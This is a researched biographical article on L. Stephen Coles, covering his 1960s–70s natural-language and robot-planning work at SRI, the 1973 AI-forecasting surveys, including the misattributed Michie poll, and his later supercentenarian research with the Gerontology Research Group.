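# L. Stephen Coles: from artificial intelligence research at SRI to the study of ageing

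## Education and first work on answering questions about pictures

L. Stephen Coles (1941–2014) was an American computer scientist and physician. In the late 1960s and early 1970s he worked on artificial intelligence at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, which became SRI International in 1977. He wrote programs that accepted questions and commands in English, and he helped run an early survey of what experts expected of AI. He later trained in medicine and began studying ageing. In 1990 he co-founded the Gerontology Research Group in Los Angeles, and much of his later work concerned people aged 110 or older.

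Coles took a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, then a master's in mathematics at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and then a doctorate in systems and communication sciences at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the Brain Preservation Foundation's memorial page, *Leslie Stephen Coles*. The Carnegie Institute became Carnegie Mellon after a merger in 1967, and Coles's dissertation, *Syntax directed interpretation of natural language* (1967), still carries the old name. The Chessprogramming wiki's *L. Stephen Coles* dates the thesis to 1967 but the doctorate to 1969. 1967 is more likely for both, since an SRI report of May 1968 already refers to "Dr. L. S. Coles". Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research at Carnegie, and Laurent Siklóssy reprinted the thesis in their 1972 collection *Representation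 and Meaning*.

Perlis, Iturriaga and Standish (1966) thank Coles, then a student, for suggestions on the manuscript of *A Definition of Formula Algol*. Formula Algol extended the programming language ALGOL 60 so that a program could manipulate formulas and lists as well as numbers, and Coles used it for the grammar of his own first program. As a student he also helped write a monitor program for an interactive graphical display, which he and two co-authors published in 1969. In April 1967 he lost at chess to the program Mac Hack VI. He then sent Simon and Allen Newell a memorandum, recorded on the Chessprogramming wiki, in which he worried about the state of computer chess at Carnegie.

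### Question answering in the 1960s

A question-answering system was a program that stored facts and answered questions about them, including questions whose answers nobody had entered. *Research on Intelligent Question-Answering Systems* (Raphael, 1968), the final report on two years of SRI work for the US Air Force, describes the aim as a system that accepts facts, retrieves items from memory and makes the deductions needed for an answer. Unlike an index or a catalogue, such a program should be able to deduce that a finger is part of an arm from the facts that a finger is part of a hand and a hand is part of an arm.

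English was a separate difficulty. Daniel Bobrow's well-known STUDENT program of 1964 solved algebra story problems typed in what Bobrow's abstract, reproduced in hopl.info's *STUDENT*, calls "a comfortable but restricted subset of English". It worked largely by matching sentences against stored patterns with blanks in them, a method that can work well in a narrow subject but involves little real analysis of grammar. Schwarcz, Burger and Simmons surveyed the field in *A Deductive Question-Answerer for Natural Language Inference* (1970) and found that most researchers had worked on either the English or the deduction and had paid the other minimal attention. The collections of facts were also small, as Coles himself complained in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Information Retrieval* (1971). In that paper he tried to extend the techniques to a larger file, a compilation of physical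 laws and effects for engineers and scientists.

What Coles brought to this was a way of getting from English to logic. The logic in question was the first-order predicate calculus, a formal language with names for objects, symbols for their properties and relations, and two quantifiers: ∀, "for all", and ∃, "there is at least one". "Every circle is inside a square" becomes

∀x (Circle(x) → ∃y (Square(y) ∧ Inside(x, y)))

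or, read aloud, "for every x, if x is a circle, then there is a y such that y is a square and x is inside y". The arrow stands for "if … then" and ∧ for "and".

The notation uses the order of the quantifiers to distinguish meanings that English can leave ambiguous. With ∃y at the front, the formula means that one particular square contains all the circles, which is a much stronger claim. Schwarcz and his co-authors admitted that their program, Protosynthex III, could not record this order. It stored "Every ocean is sailed by some ships" and "Some ships sail every ocean" identically.

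### Answers by refutation

Once the facts and the question are in predicate calculus, a program called a theorem prover can look for the answer by searching for a proof that a statement follows from given axioms. The prover at SRI used the resolution principle, which the logician Alan Robinson had published in 1965. It worked by refutation, which means it assumed that the answer was no and tried to derive a contradiction.

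Take the finger and the arm. The program holds three facts:

1. Part(finger, hand)
2. Part(hand, arm)
3. For all x, y and z: if Part(x, y) and Part(y, z), then Part(x, z)

For resolution, the third fact must be written as a list of alternatives: either x is not part of y, or y is not part of z, or x is part of z. When the user asks whether a finger is part of an arm, the program adds the denial, "a finger is not part of an arm", and looks for two statements that contradict each other. If x is "finger" and z is "arm", the last alternative in the third fact contradicts the denial. Removing both leaves "either a finger is not part of y, or y is not part of an arm". If y is "hand", the first fact rules out the first alternative. The remaining statement, "a hand is not part of an arm", contradicts the second fact, so the denial is false and the answer is yes.

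Raphael notes that a theorem prover, used in the most obvious way, can answer only "true or false" queries. It can answer other questions if the program keeps track of the substitutions it makes during the proof. To answer "What is a hand part of?", the program assumes that a hand is not part of anything. Substituting "arm" for "anything" contradicts the second fact, that a hand is part of an arm, so the answer is "arm".

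Robinson's method is complete, meaning that a long enough search will find a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms. If a statement does not follow, the search may never stop, and no general procedure can determine in advance whether a given statement follows. The program can answer "no" only by proving the opposite statement, because failing to find a proof does not show that the original is false. If it can prove neither, it cannot answer the question.

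SRI's first question-answering system, QA1, stored facts in an elaborate structure of linked lists and drew inferences by ad hoc rules. Cordell Green and Bertram Raphael built its successor, QA2, around a theorem prover. QA2 had a simpler memory and could answer a wider range of questions. By May 1968 a more efficient version of the prover was nearly ready, and SRI went on to use Green and Raphael's next system, QA3, both to answer questions and to plan a robot's actions.

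The robot was SRI's other large AI project of those years. In its proposal of December 1965, *Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance*, SRI envisaged machines that could carry out reconnaissance missions then thought to require human intelligence. The result was more modest, and probably more useful to research. In *A Mobile Automaton*, Nilsson describes a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors like a cat's whiskers, controlled by an SDS-940 computer over a two-way radio link. The vehicle was nicknamed Shakey. Research on it ran from 1966 to 1972, and according to Nilsson (1984) in *Shakey The Robot*, it could perform tasks that required planning, finding a route and rearranging simple objects.

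A theorem prover can plan the actions of a robot that pushes boxes if the plan is framed as the answer to a question. The programmer writes an axiom for each action, stating what will be true after the robot performs it. For example, if the robot pushes a box to a place, the result is a situation in which the box is at that place. The prover can then answer the question "Is there a situation in which the box is at the door?" by constructing a proof. The proof replaces "a situation" with a sequence of actions that leads there, and this sequence is the plan. Raphael reported in 1968 that the SRI prover had already constructed solutions of this kind.

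Anyone who wanted to ask QA2 a question or set the robot a goal had to translate it into predicate calculus by hand.

### GRANIS and the 1968 paper

Coles had been working on that translation since Carnegie, with pictures as his subject. His program, GRANIS, answered English questions about drawings. He described a system of this kind in *An on-line question-answering system with natural language and pictorial input*, presented at the 1968 national conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. He called the method "syntax-directed interpretation", which is nearly the title of his dissertation, so the paper presumably reports much the same work.

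The user drew a simple line drawing on a display console and entered a sentence in simple English. The program parsed the sentence with a small phrase structure grammar, a set of rules for dividing a sentence into phrases and phrases into words. It accepted only sentences that these rules covered. It then translated the parsed sentence into predicate calculus and evaluated the resulting expression against the picture to determine whether it was true.

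The term "syntax-directed" came from work on compilers, the programs that translate programming languages into machine instructions. Each grammar rule is paired with a translation rule, so that the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its parts. In "Every circle is inside a square" (an illustration, not one of Coles's sentences), the grammar separates "every circle" from "is inside a square". "Every circle" supplies the outer part of the formula, ∀x (Circle(x) → …), with a gap for the claim about x. "A square" supplies ∃y (Square(y) ∧ …), with a gap of its own, which "is inside" fills with Inside(x, y). Together, these pieces make the formula given earlier. The advantage over STUDENT's stored patterns is that a few rules cover a great many sentences, because phrases can nest inside other phrases.

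Checking a formula against a drawing is much easier than proving a theorem. A drawing contains a finite number of figures, so a program can test "every circle is inside a square" by looking for a square around each circle in turn, and the search always ends. Because everything relevant is on the screen, a circle with no square around it makes the sentence false, whereas a theorem prover with an incomplete stock of facts might be unable to decide. Protosynthex III, which had no negation, either answered a question positively or did not answer it.

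The picture could also help resolve grammatical ambiguity, which is arguably the most interesting idea in the paper. English sentences often have more than one grammatical structure. "Is the circle above the square in the triangle?" could mean "Is the circle above the square that is in the triangle?" or "Is the circle that is above the square in the triangle?" Grammar alone is not enough to tell which is meant. But if the drawing has two squares and only one is in the triangle, the user must have meant the first, because in the second "the square" could be either one. Coles was right to claim only that a picture could resolve an ambiguity "under certain conditions", because if the drawing has a single square and it is inside the triangle, both readings make sense and the picture doesn't help.

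Others had already worked on parts of this problem. *A Programmed Formalizer for a Fragment of English* describes a program at the US National Bureau of Standards that turned English sentences into symbolic logic for a "picture language machine", though another program had to parse the sentences first. In the summer of 1965, a researcher at the RCA Laboratories in Princeton worked out a method for answering restricted English questions about elementary drawings. The method produced a flow chart for a program that could then infer the answer. Coles reviewed the paper on this method in *R69-30 Automatic Question-Answering of English-Like Questions About Simple Diagrams* (1969). He thought it was well written, but that its one major deficiency was having taken three and a half years to appear when this was a "rapidly moving field".

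GRANIS had information only about the drawing it was given, and its grammar was small. Schwarcz and his co-authors classed it with a program by Jared Darlington that checked logical arguments stated in English. They wrote that both programs could translate English into predicate calculus and test the result, but that these two functions had little to do with each other. In their view, neither program was a question-answering system in the usual sense, with a store of facts to draw on, and neither could express its answers in flexible English. Schwarcz and his co-authors were presenting a competing program, whose selling point was that it combined the parts others had kept separate, but their criticisms seem fair on the facts.

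The separation was convenient because a translator that produces ordinary predicate calculus does not depend on how its output is used, and the SRI question answerer took its input in the same language. Green and Raphael's paper for the 1968 conference mentions Coles among those who had isolated the problem of translating English into a formal language that a question answerer might take as input. At SRI he connected the two. Raphael credits him with the system's English interface and reports that users could now converse with the question answerer in a subset of English. The claim was limited to statements about "a well-defined problem domain", which a program could "frequently" translate. The robot's surroundings, a few rooms containing simple objects, were such a domain, and Coles's next program, ENGROB, extended the use of English to the robot.

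## Talking to a robot in English

ENGROB was Coles's program for conversing with SRI's robot. He presented it in *Talking with a Robot in English* (1969), at the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Washington. The user would type statements, questions and commands in simple English, and the robot would remember, reply or act. This was harder than answering questions about a drawing, as GRANIS did, because the robot might not have seen everything in the room and its actions changed the room.

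The design had six parts. A syntax analyser worked out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and a semantic interpreter turned the result into predicate calculus. The axiom model held the program's facts about the robot's surroundings, and a theorem prover, QA3, drew conclusions from them. A sentence generator put answers into English, and an action generator turned plans into instructions for the robot.

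Coles's example was the request "Bring me a small cube at 3:00 p.m." ENGROB could not yet carry it out. The program was only partly implemented when he wrote, and the dialogue containing this request was a target for the following months.

### From a sentence to a formula

The grammar was a list of rules that operated on a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes items only at one end, the top. To apply a rule, the program compared the top of the stack with the rule's pattern. If they matched, it replaced the matching items, ran a meaning rule attached to the grammar rule, read the next word and jumped to another rule. Compiler writers in the 1960s used rules of much the same form to analyse programming languages.

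The phrase "a small cube" can serve as an example, with two rules simplified. The program has read the three words and put their categories on the stack in the order article, adjective, noun, with the noun at the top.

1. The first rule looks for an adjective followed by a noun. It replaces the pair with a single noun, and its meaning rule joins the two meanings into Small(x) ∧ Cube(x). It reads no new word, and it jumps back to itself in case another adjective is waiting, as in "a small red cube".
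2. No adjective is left, so the program tries the second rule, which looks for an article followed by a noun. It replaces them with a noun phrase, and its meaning rule produces ∃x (Small(x) ∧ Cube(x) ∧ …), with a gap for whatever the sentence goes on to say about the cube. It then reads the next word, "at", and jumps to the rules for what can follow a noun phrase.

The phrase "at 3:00 p.m." has the same form as "at the door", and "Bring me a small cube at the door" could well refer to a cube already at the door. A time can only modify "bring", since cubes do not have times, but a grammar based only on nouns and prepositions cannot distinguish the two phrases.

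The grammar was also transformational, according to *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute* (Raphael, 1972). A transformational grammar treats some sentences as rearrangements of others. "Is the cube small?" is a rearrangement of "The cube is small", and "Bring me a cube" is roughly "You will bring me a cube" with two words missing. This means one set of meaning rules can serve for statements, questions and commands. But Coles found that adding transformations slowed the parsing of simple sentences, which make up most of a robot's command language.

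Leaving the time aside, a simplified translation of the request, in the style that SRI used for robot problems, would be

∃x ∃s (Small(x) ∧ Cube(x) ∧ Position(x, user, s))

This means "there is an object x and a situation s such that x is a small cube and, in situation s, x is where the user is". A situation is the state of the room at one moment. Each action produces a new situation, so the formula can express "after the push", but 3:00 p.m. would need something extra, such as an instruction to hold the finished plan until then. Even that instruction would not specify whether the robot should set off or arrive at three.

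### From a formula to the wheels

*Research on Intelligent Automata* (Nilsson, 1970) describes the robot system as it stood in early 1969, including an English program based on Coles's work. It shows how the remaining steps could work.

Some programs scanned a grid map of the room, named each cluster of occupied squares, and entered the cluster's location and size in the axiom model. The user could add other facts by typing in simple English. At that time the camera programs could identify only empty floor, so the robot could record that something stood at a certain spot, but the user would have had to tell it that the thing was a cube. The smallest squares on the map were about a foot across, so the cube could not have been very small.

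Suppose that the object B1 is a small cube at position (3, 5) and the user is at (7, 2), measured in feet. In symbols, the axiom about pushing is

∀x ∀p ∀s Position(x, p, Push(x, p, s))

Push(x, p, s) is the situation that results when the robot starts in situation s and pushes x to place p. To find a plan, the prover assumes that no small cube is ever at (7, 2). B1 is a small cube, so it follows that B1 is never at (7, 2). The axiom contradicts this, because B1 is there after a push. If the robot starts from the present situation, the substitution that produced the contradiction is

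s = Push(B1, (7, 2), present)

and this is the plan.

A further program then translated each Push into one of the robot's built-in commands, which had two-letter names. The command for pushing was PU, and it took five numbers: the two coordinates of the object, its size, and the two coordinates of the destination. The program obtained the first three by calling QA3 again, this time to prove that B1 had a position and a size in the present situation. PU then divided the job into smaller movements:

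1. It calculated where the robot should stand to push the cube in the right direction.
2. It planned a route to that spot around any obstacles, and the robot drove there.
3. The robot turned to face the destination.
4. It drove forward until it bumped into the cube, and the bump stopped the motors automatically.
5. The computer overrode the automatic stop, and the robot pushed the cube the required distance.

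Each step of the motors moved the robot 1/32 of an inch. The push from (3, 5) to (7, 2) is five feet, or 1,920 steps. The robot had no arm, so it could "bring" an object only by pushing it.

Some commands did not need a proof, so the English program skipped QA3 and called a routine directly, such as PU or TE. TE took the robot to a given position. Questions that required no action went to QA3, and the program typed the answer in English. It could also report in English that the robot had carried out a task.

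### Why the proofs took so long

Coles found that the theorem prover took most of the processing time. One cause was that a prover can usually combine many pairs of statements at each step, and most combinations lead nowhere. Rosen (1970), in *An Experimental Mobile Automaton*, calls theorem proving SRI's most powerful planning method to date, but notes that it generated a large search tree and needed a lot of computation.

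Another cause was the number of axioms needed to state what an action leaves alone. Consider a task that the robot did perform, pushing three objects together. If the first object is already at (3, 5), the plan is

Push(OB3, (3, 5), Push(OB2, (3, 5), present))

which reads from the inside out: push the second object to (3, 5), then the third. To prove that this works, QA3 must show that OB2 is still at (3, 5) after the robot has pushed OB3. People take this for granted. The axiom about pushing given above does not imply it, because it covers only the object that the robot pushes. Nilsson gives a second axiom for the purpose, in which ¬ means "not":

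∀x ∀y ∀p ∀q ∀s ((Position(x, p, s) ∧ ¬Same(x, y)) → Position(x, p, Push(y, q, s)))

In words, an object stays where it is when the robot pushes a different one.

Raphael gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room and close a window. The prover is given the fact that the window is open before the robot moves. To prove that it is still open afterwards, the prover needs an axiom stating that going from one place to another does not change whether a window is open. AI researchers call this the frame problem. With five kinds of action and ten kinds of property, a programmer might have to write up to fifty such axioms, and each of them gives the prover more combinations to try. The wording of the axioms also mattered. Nilsson admits that one could easily write axioms for the three-object task with which QA3 would fail, so the robot's plans depended partly on the programmer's intelligence.

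Because of this difficulty, SRI gave up this way of representing actions as a general method. For the second version of the robot system, complete by early 1972, the group wrote STRIPS, a planner that combined theorem proving with heuristics, or rules of thumb for guiding a search.

### What the robot could do

SRI finished the first complete version of the system late in 1969. It accepted limited English, and Raphael gives "GO TO POSITION (X, Y)" and "PUSH THE THREE OBJECTS TOGETHER" as typical commands. Neither is much like a request for a small cube at three o'clock, but the second leaves the machine to work out where the objects are and where they should end up.

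The computer had 64,000 words of memory (under 200 kilobytes), which was just enough for the simplest problems. Fitting the programs into it was becoming more work than the research. The system also kept separate descriptions of the room for geometry and for logic, and it could not update them all at once, so they became inconsistent.

Rosen describes a harder task, in which the robot had to push a box off a low platform that it could not climb onto by itself. The programmers had supplied general axioms about using a ramp to get from the floor to a raised surface. The system used these to work out a plan to find the ramp, push it to the platform, drive up, and push the box off. In October 1970 Coles wrote an SRI technical note on an experiment in robot tool use, presumably this one.

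The reasoning worked, but the robot failed quite often. Its wheels slipped, it had the positions of objects slightly wrong, or a push went astray, and it did not check its progress. Raphael judged that a long plan had virtually no chance of success even when it was essentially correct. If each action succeeds nine times in ten, for example, a plan of ten actions succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. English was probably one of the smaller obstacles by this stage. SRI was still interested in it, and by 1972 had begun a speech project in the hope of directing the robot through a microphone.

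### Language and knowledge of the world

Coles argued that linguists should study how people apply their knowledge of the world to language. In the robot command "Push the cube up the ramp and leave it there", "it" is the cube. In "Push the cube up the ramp and then move it away from the platform", "it" is more likely to be the ramp. The grammar allows either reading in both sentences, so a listener decides by thinking about cubes, ramps and what someone might want done with them. GRANIS had already used a drawing to choose between two readings of a question, and a robot could in principle use its model of the room in the same way on a larger scale.

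Coles also had doubts about his own approach, and others had found a related weakness. Schwarcz and colleagues complained that the part of a program that analysed sentences was generally connected to the part that made deductions only by a shared formal language. The second part therefore could not use anything the first had worked out about which statements made sense. Coles's link to the SRI question answerer was of this kind.

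Their own program, Protosynthex III, stored patterns for events that could happen, such as "animal eats food", and used them both to rule out readings of a sentence that made no sense and to narrow the search for an answer. This is a fair point against ENGROB in particular, because ENGROB spent most of its time in the prover. But Protosynthex III had a much weaker logic and could not have proved that a plan for moving three boxes would work. Schwarcz and his co-authors thought their program could become practically useful with large collections of data, but only if they changed both how it stored facts and how it searched them.

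That was close to the general opinion in 1970. Programs could answer questions about a small set of facts in a small subset of English, though imperfectly. Nobody had shown that the same methods would work with a dictionary of several thousand words, and the field's reviewers suspected that they might not.

### A file of physical laws

Coles took up the question of size in his 1971 paper on information retrieval, this time without a robot. He used a file of physical laws and effects that contained 105 basic items and that the user could query in restricted English. He objected that ordinary retrieval systems had rigid data structures and inflexible query languages.

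A list of physical effects suits a theorem prover because a useful answer may combine several entries. Suppose an engineer wants a device that turns pressure into light. One entry might be that pressure on certain crystals produces a voltage, and another that a voltage makes certain materials glow. Neither is enough alone, and a search for entries containing both "pressure" and "light" would find nothing. A prover can connect the two, just as it deduces that a finger is part of an arm.

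Even 105 items made a large file for a prover, because the difficulty grows much faster than the file does. There are 10,920 ways to choose two different items in order from a set of 105, and more than 1.1 million ways to choose three. A prover does not have to try them all, but it needs a way to avoid most of them, and this was the same problem that had slowed ENGROB.

### Jason and unreliable sensors

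In 1972 Coles was also editing, with Richard Fikes, the newsletter of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on artificial intelligence. His later robot work concerned a different machine, Jason, which was at Berkeley and had an onboard microprocessor. Coles (1975) reports on it in *Decision Analysis for an Experimental Robot with Unreliable Sensors*.

The experiment was a version of the "monkey and bananas" problem, a standard AI puzzle in which a monkey must realise that it can reach bananas hanging from the ceiling by pushing a box underneath them and climbing up. SRI's task with the ramp and the platform has the same structure. The new element was uncertainty. Jason could act at once or first gather information from a sensor that might be wrong. It compared these plans by their expected cost, which is the average of a plan's possible costs weighted by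 their probabilities.

In a made-up example, the box is in one of two rooms, and the robot gives the left room a probability of 60 per cent. Going to a room takes 10 units of effort, and going to the wrong one first adds another 20. If the robot goes straight to the left room, its expected effort is 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18. For 2 units, it can first consult a sensor that is correct 90 per cent of the time, whichever room the box is in. If it then goes where the sensor indicates, the expected effort is 2 + 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 14, so it should consult the sensor. With a sensor that is correct only 65 per cent of the time, the expected effort is 2 + 10 + 0.35 × 20 = 19, and the robot does better to go straight to the left room.

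## The 1973 survey of AI experts

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) was presented at the third International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held at Stanford in August 1973. It reported a survey that asked experts what products AI might lead to, when they would appear, and whether their effects would be desirable. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler worked at the Lockheed Research Laboratory in Palo Alto, and their co-authors, Coles and Jay M. Tenenbaum, worked at SRI.

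The authors' names are grouped by employer and alphabetical within each pair, so their order doesn't show how much Coles contributed. He was well placed to help because the August issue of the SIGART Newsletter (1973) still lists him as editor, and he would have known who in the field was working on what. Coles was also due to chair a session on natural language systems at the conference, and he had written a paper on a low-cost robot with M. H. Smith of Berkeley. The session and the robot talk were both scheduled for the Tuesday afternoon, so Smith presumably gave the talk.

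*Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), in the newsletter's October issue, lists three sessions that week on the funding, applications and impact of AI, in addition to the survey paper, and calls this a "timely burst of attention". The organisers also planned a public discussion of how much of human intelligence computers could and should equal or exceed.

### The Delphi method

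The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the method in the 1950s and named it after the Greek oracle.

The organisers choose a panel and send each member a questionnaire. They summarise the answers, usually as a median and a range, and return the summary without revealing who answered what. Members whose answers were far from the rest may have to give reasons, which the organisers also pass on without names. Everyone then answers again. The organisers stop when the answers have more or less settled.

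Suppose seven experts estimate when someone will build a prototype of a typewriter that takes dictation. They answer 1978, 1980, 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2050. The median, or middle answer, is 1985. The average is almost 1995, because the answer of 2050 pulls it up. If the expert who answered 2050 had said "never" instead, the answers would have no average, but the median would still be 1985.

The organisers report the median and the range of the middle five answers, 1980 to 2000. The expert who said 2050 explains that many phrases sound alike, so the machine would have to follow what the speaker is talking about. This persuades some of the others. In the next round the answers are 1983, 1985, 1988, 1990, 1992, 1995 and 2020. The median moves to 1990, and the middle five answers now span only ten years.

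The anonymity is there so that nobody has to defer to a famous colleague or defend an earlier guess in public. That was a sensible precaution in AI, a small field in which several leaders had already made well-known predictions.

But a forecast can be wrong even when the panel agrees on it. People may move towards the median because they have learned something or because they dislike disagreeing with the group, and the numbers look the same either way. Further rounds also cannot correct a mistake that the whole panel shares. If everyone underestimates how hard it is for a machine to follow a conversation, the panel will converge on a date that is too early.

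### Products and their consequences

Firschein and colleagues divided AI into areas and imagined products that might result from progress in the field. They then asked their panel when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be commercially available. The panel also judged whether the products' applications and wider implications were possible and desirable.

SRI's own robot illustrates why a forecaster would want two dates. It was arguably already a prototype of a robot that obeys English commands, but it was far too unreliable to sell. Experts asked for a single date would each have to decide whether to forecast the prototype or the commercial product.

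Desirability needs its own question because one product can have very different uses. A dictation machine could transcribe a doctor's notes or tapped telephone calls for the police. An expert might think both uses equally possible but welcome only one. AI researchers were not necessarily the right people to ask about desirability. They knew what programs could do, but they had no special knowledge of medicine, policing or employment, and they had chosen to spend their careers on the technology.

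Forecasts about products are easier to check than forecasts about intelligence in general, but they still need careful definitions. If a translation program goes on sale in the predicted year but translates badly, it could count for or against the forecast. The authors were cautious about intelligence in general, describing machines in their abstract as "still remote" from human thought in complexity. Coles was similarly cautious about how much English a robot could understand.

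### Michie's poll

Later writers on AI forecasting have taken more interest in a table near the end of the paper, which came from a different survey. Donald Michie, director of a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University, had published the results in *Nature* that February. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field.

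One question was how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the level of an adult human. Michie drew the answers as a graph. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, used the table in the 1973 conference paper because it was easier to read:

| Estimated time | Share of answers | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
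| 20 years or less | 27% | by 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | after 2022 |

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding.

The poll also covered industrial benefits, and what AI and the study of the brain might contribute to each other. Most respondents expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Another question covered the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

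*Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, leaves open whether Michie ran the poll himself. Archival evidence suggests that he did. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found that Michie had used the same questionnaire in June 1972 at a conference he had organised on the social implications of machine intelligence at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Several of the ten participants, including Cordell Green, Alan Robinson and Daniel Bobrow, had worked on the same problems as Coles.

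Michie gave the participants two copies of the questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. This resembles two rounds of a Delphi study, except that the experts spent the time between rounds arguing face to face. They discussed loss of control over systems too complex to understand, the help AI might give political megalomaniacs, and benefits for education, science and the arts. But John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought it "too early to speculate".

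William Olson, the director of the villa, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. The panel that Firschein and his co-authors consulted arguably needed them too, at least to judge what was desirable.

Michie made only modest claims for the poll. He wrote that forecasting AI had no objective basis yet, and that one could only collect subjective opinions and suggest what more objective studies might examine.

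### One poll counted twice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley has a dataset of AI predictions that includes Michie's poll and a survey attributed to "Firschein and Coles". In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) noticed that the second entry appeared to be an accidental duplicate of the first. The conference paper mentions Michie's poll, and someone had apparently mistaken the table for the authors' own result.

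The figures of 27, 32 and 42 per cent are neither Coles's forecast nor his panel's. The mistake was easy to make because both surveys were published in 1973 and recorded the opinions of AI experts, and the conference paper contained a survey of its own. Shortening the list of four authors to "Firschein and Coles" also gave Coles more prominence than he had on the title page.

The error matters because so few early forecasts exist. Apart from this poll, the dataset contains only eleven predictions from before 1980. Anyone who counted the poll twice would think that two groups of experts had independently reached the same view in the early 1970s.

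Grace counts 63 respondents and Michie 67. Perhaps four people skipped the question about human-level intelligence, since Michie's wording shows that not everyone answered the question about a takeover. Either number is more than all the predictions in the MIRI dataset up to 2005, when the next large survey appeared. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey before 2005 on when AI would reach roughly human level. The Delphi study does not count as one, because its dates were for particular products.

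### Were early researchers too optimistic?

Some of the first AI researchers expected human-level machines within a couple of decades, a view people often attribute to their whole generation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, later one of the editors who reprinted Coles's thesis, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be driving explosive growth in science by 1978. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

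Muehlhauser collected these predictions and concluded that the hype was real but is often exaggerated. Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

In 1970 *Life* magazine called SRI's robot "the first electronic person" and quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, complained that the article described the robot hurrying from office to office. SRI's group was changing computers at the time and had never demonstrated anything for the reporter.

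Michie's respondents were much less hopeful than this. Grace puts their median answer at 50 years, or 2022, compared with the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. This probably overstates the difference, because the questionnaire seems to have offered only five options, and someone who expected 35 years might have chosen 50. If the middle group's answers are spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median is about 42 years, or 2014. Even then, these researchers were no more optimistic than their successors, which is Grace's main point.

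The poll is weaker evidence about the 1950s and early 1960s. By 1972 researchers had had sixteen years since the Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the start of the field, to find out how hard the work was. Good's forecasts show this kind of change. In 1962 he put the great acceleration sixteen years away, but in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years away, and allowed ten years either side. The famous quotations are also a poor sample of opinion at any date because, as Grace points out, people who make public predictions tend to be more optimistic.

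A forecaster can also be overconfident without being optimistic, for instance by being certain that a machine will appear in 2050 and in no other year. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five famous AI predictions, including those of the Dartmouth conference, and found that experts were generally overconfident. Michie's poll apparently did not ask respondents how sure they were, so it cannot show whether they were overconfident. They did disagree with one another, which readers can miss when only the median is quoted.

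When Grace wrote in 2015, only the respondents who had said 20 years or less, about a quarter of the total, had turned out to be wrong. The 20-to-50-year range ended in 2022. Few people would say that a computer had the general intelligence of an adult by then, and if none did, 59 per cent of the respondents were too optimistic after all. Only a machine that arrived within 50 years could have refuted the other 42 per cent, because "more than 50 years" has no upper limit. The size of the middle group's error depends on when such a machine appears and what counts as one. An expert who said 50 years in 1972 may have been wrong by only a few years, whereas Good's date of 1978 was wrong by more than four decades.

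## Medicine and the Gerontology Research Group

After his work on robots, Coles earned a medical degree at Stanford University and interned in obstetrics and gynaecology at Jackson Memorial Hospital in Miami. He probably trained between 1975, when he published his paper on the robot Jason, and 1986, when he began teaching at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to an Associated Press obituary, Galvan's *Leading researcher of world's oldest people dies*, he wanted to learn how to slow "and ultimately reverse" human ageing within 20 years.

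Accounts of Coles's position at UCLA vary. The Associated Press first called him a university professor, then corrected this to former visiting lecturer. The Gerontology Research Group's *Dr. Coles and Dr. Vaupel* describes him as a lecturer in gerontology in the chemistry and biochemistry department who had also taught for computer science, surgery and a programme for first-year students. A biography on the podcast site Podbean calls him a visiting scholar in computer science and an assistant researcher in surgery. He could have held all these posts, some at the same time, but none is a professorship.

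Coles therefore kept some connection with computer science. But the Gerontology Research Group's *Publications*, a list that begins in 1998, contains only work on ageing. He returned to AI, at least indirectly, in Reason's video interview *Who Wants to Live Forever?* Its topics included the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology, usually AI, starts to improve itself extremely fast.

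### The group and its lists

Coles founded the Gerontology Research Group (GRG) on 1 January 1990 with another physician, Steven Kaye (the group's spelling; others write "Stephen"). The group's stated goal is to slow and reverse ageing. Early members included Michael Rose, a biologist known for breeding long-lived fruit flies, and Greg Fahy, who worked on preserving organs at low temperatures.

The group began as a local discussion circle and became known for keeping records of supercentenarians, people aged 110 or more. According to the Gerontology Wiki, a fan site, the group's database grew from 68 cases in 1998 to over 1,000 by 2006. Most of these people were dead. In *Secrets of the Oldest Old*, Coles counted only 70 living supercentenarians, 66 women and 4 men. He relied on 40 volunteer correspondents around the world, who also translated birth, baptism and marriage records into English.

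From 2004 he published tables in the journal *Rejuvenation Research*, usually four a year. They listed living supercentenarians, record-holders, the earliest known case in each country, and everyone who had reached 114. He hoped that studying the longest-lived people would reveal what limits the human lifespan. In 2006 he gave a conference talk called "Why Do Supercentenarians Die So Young?"

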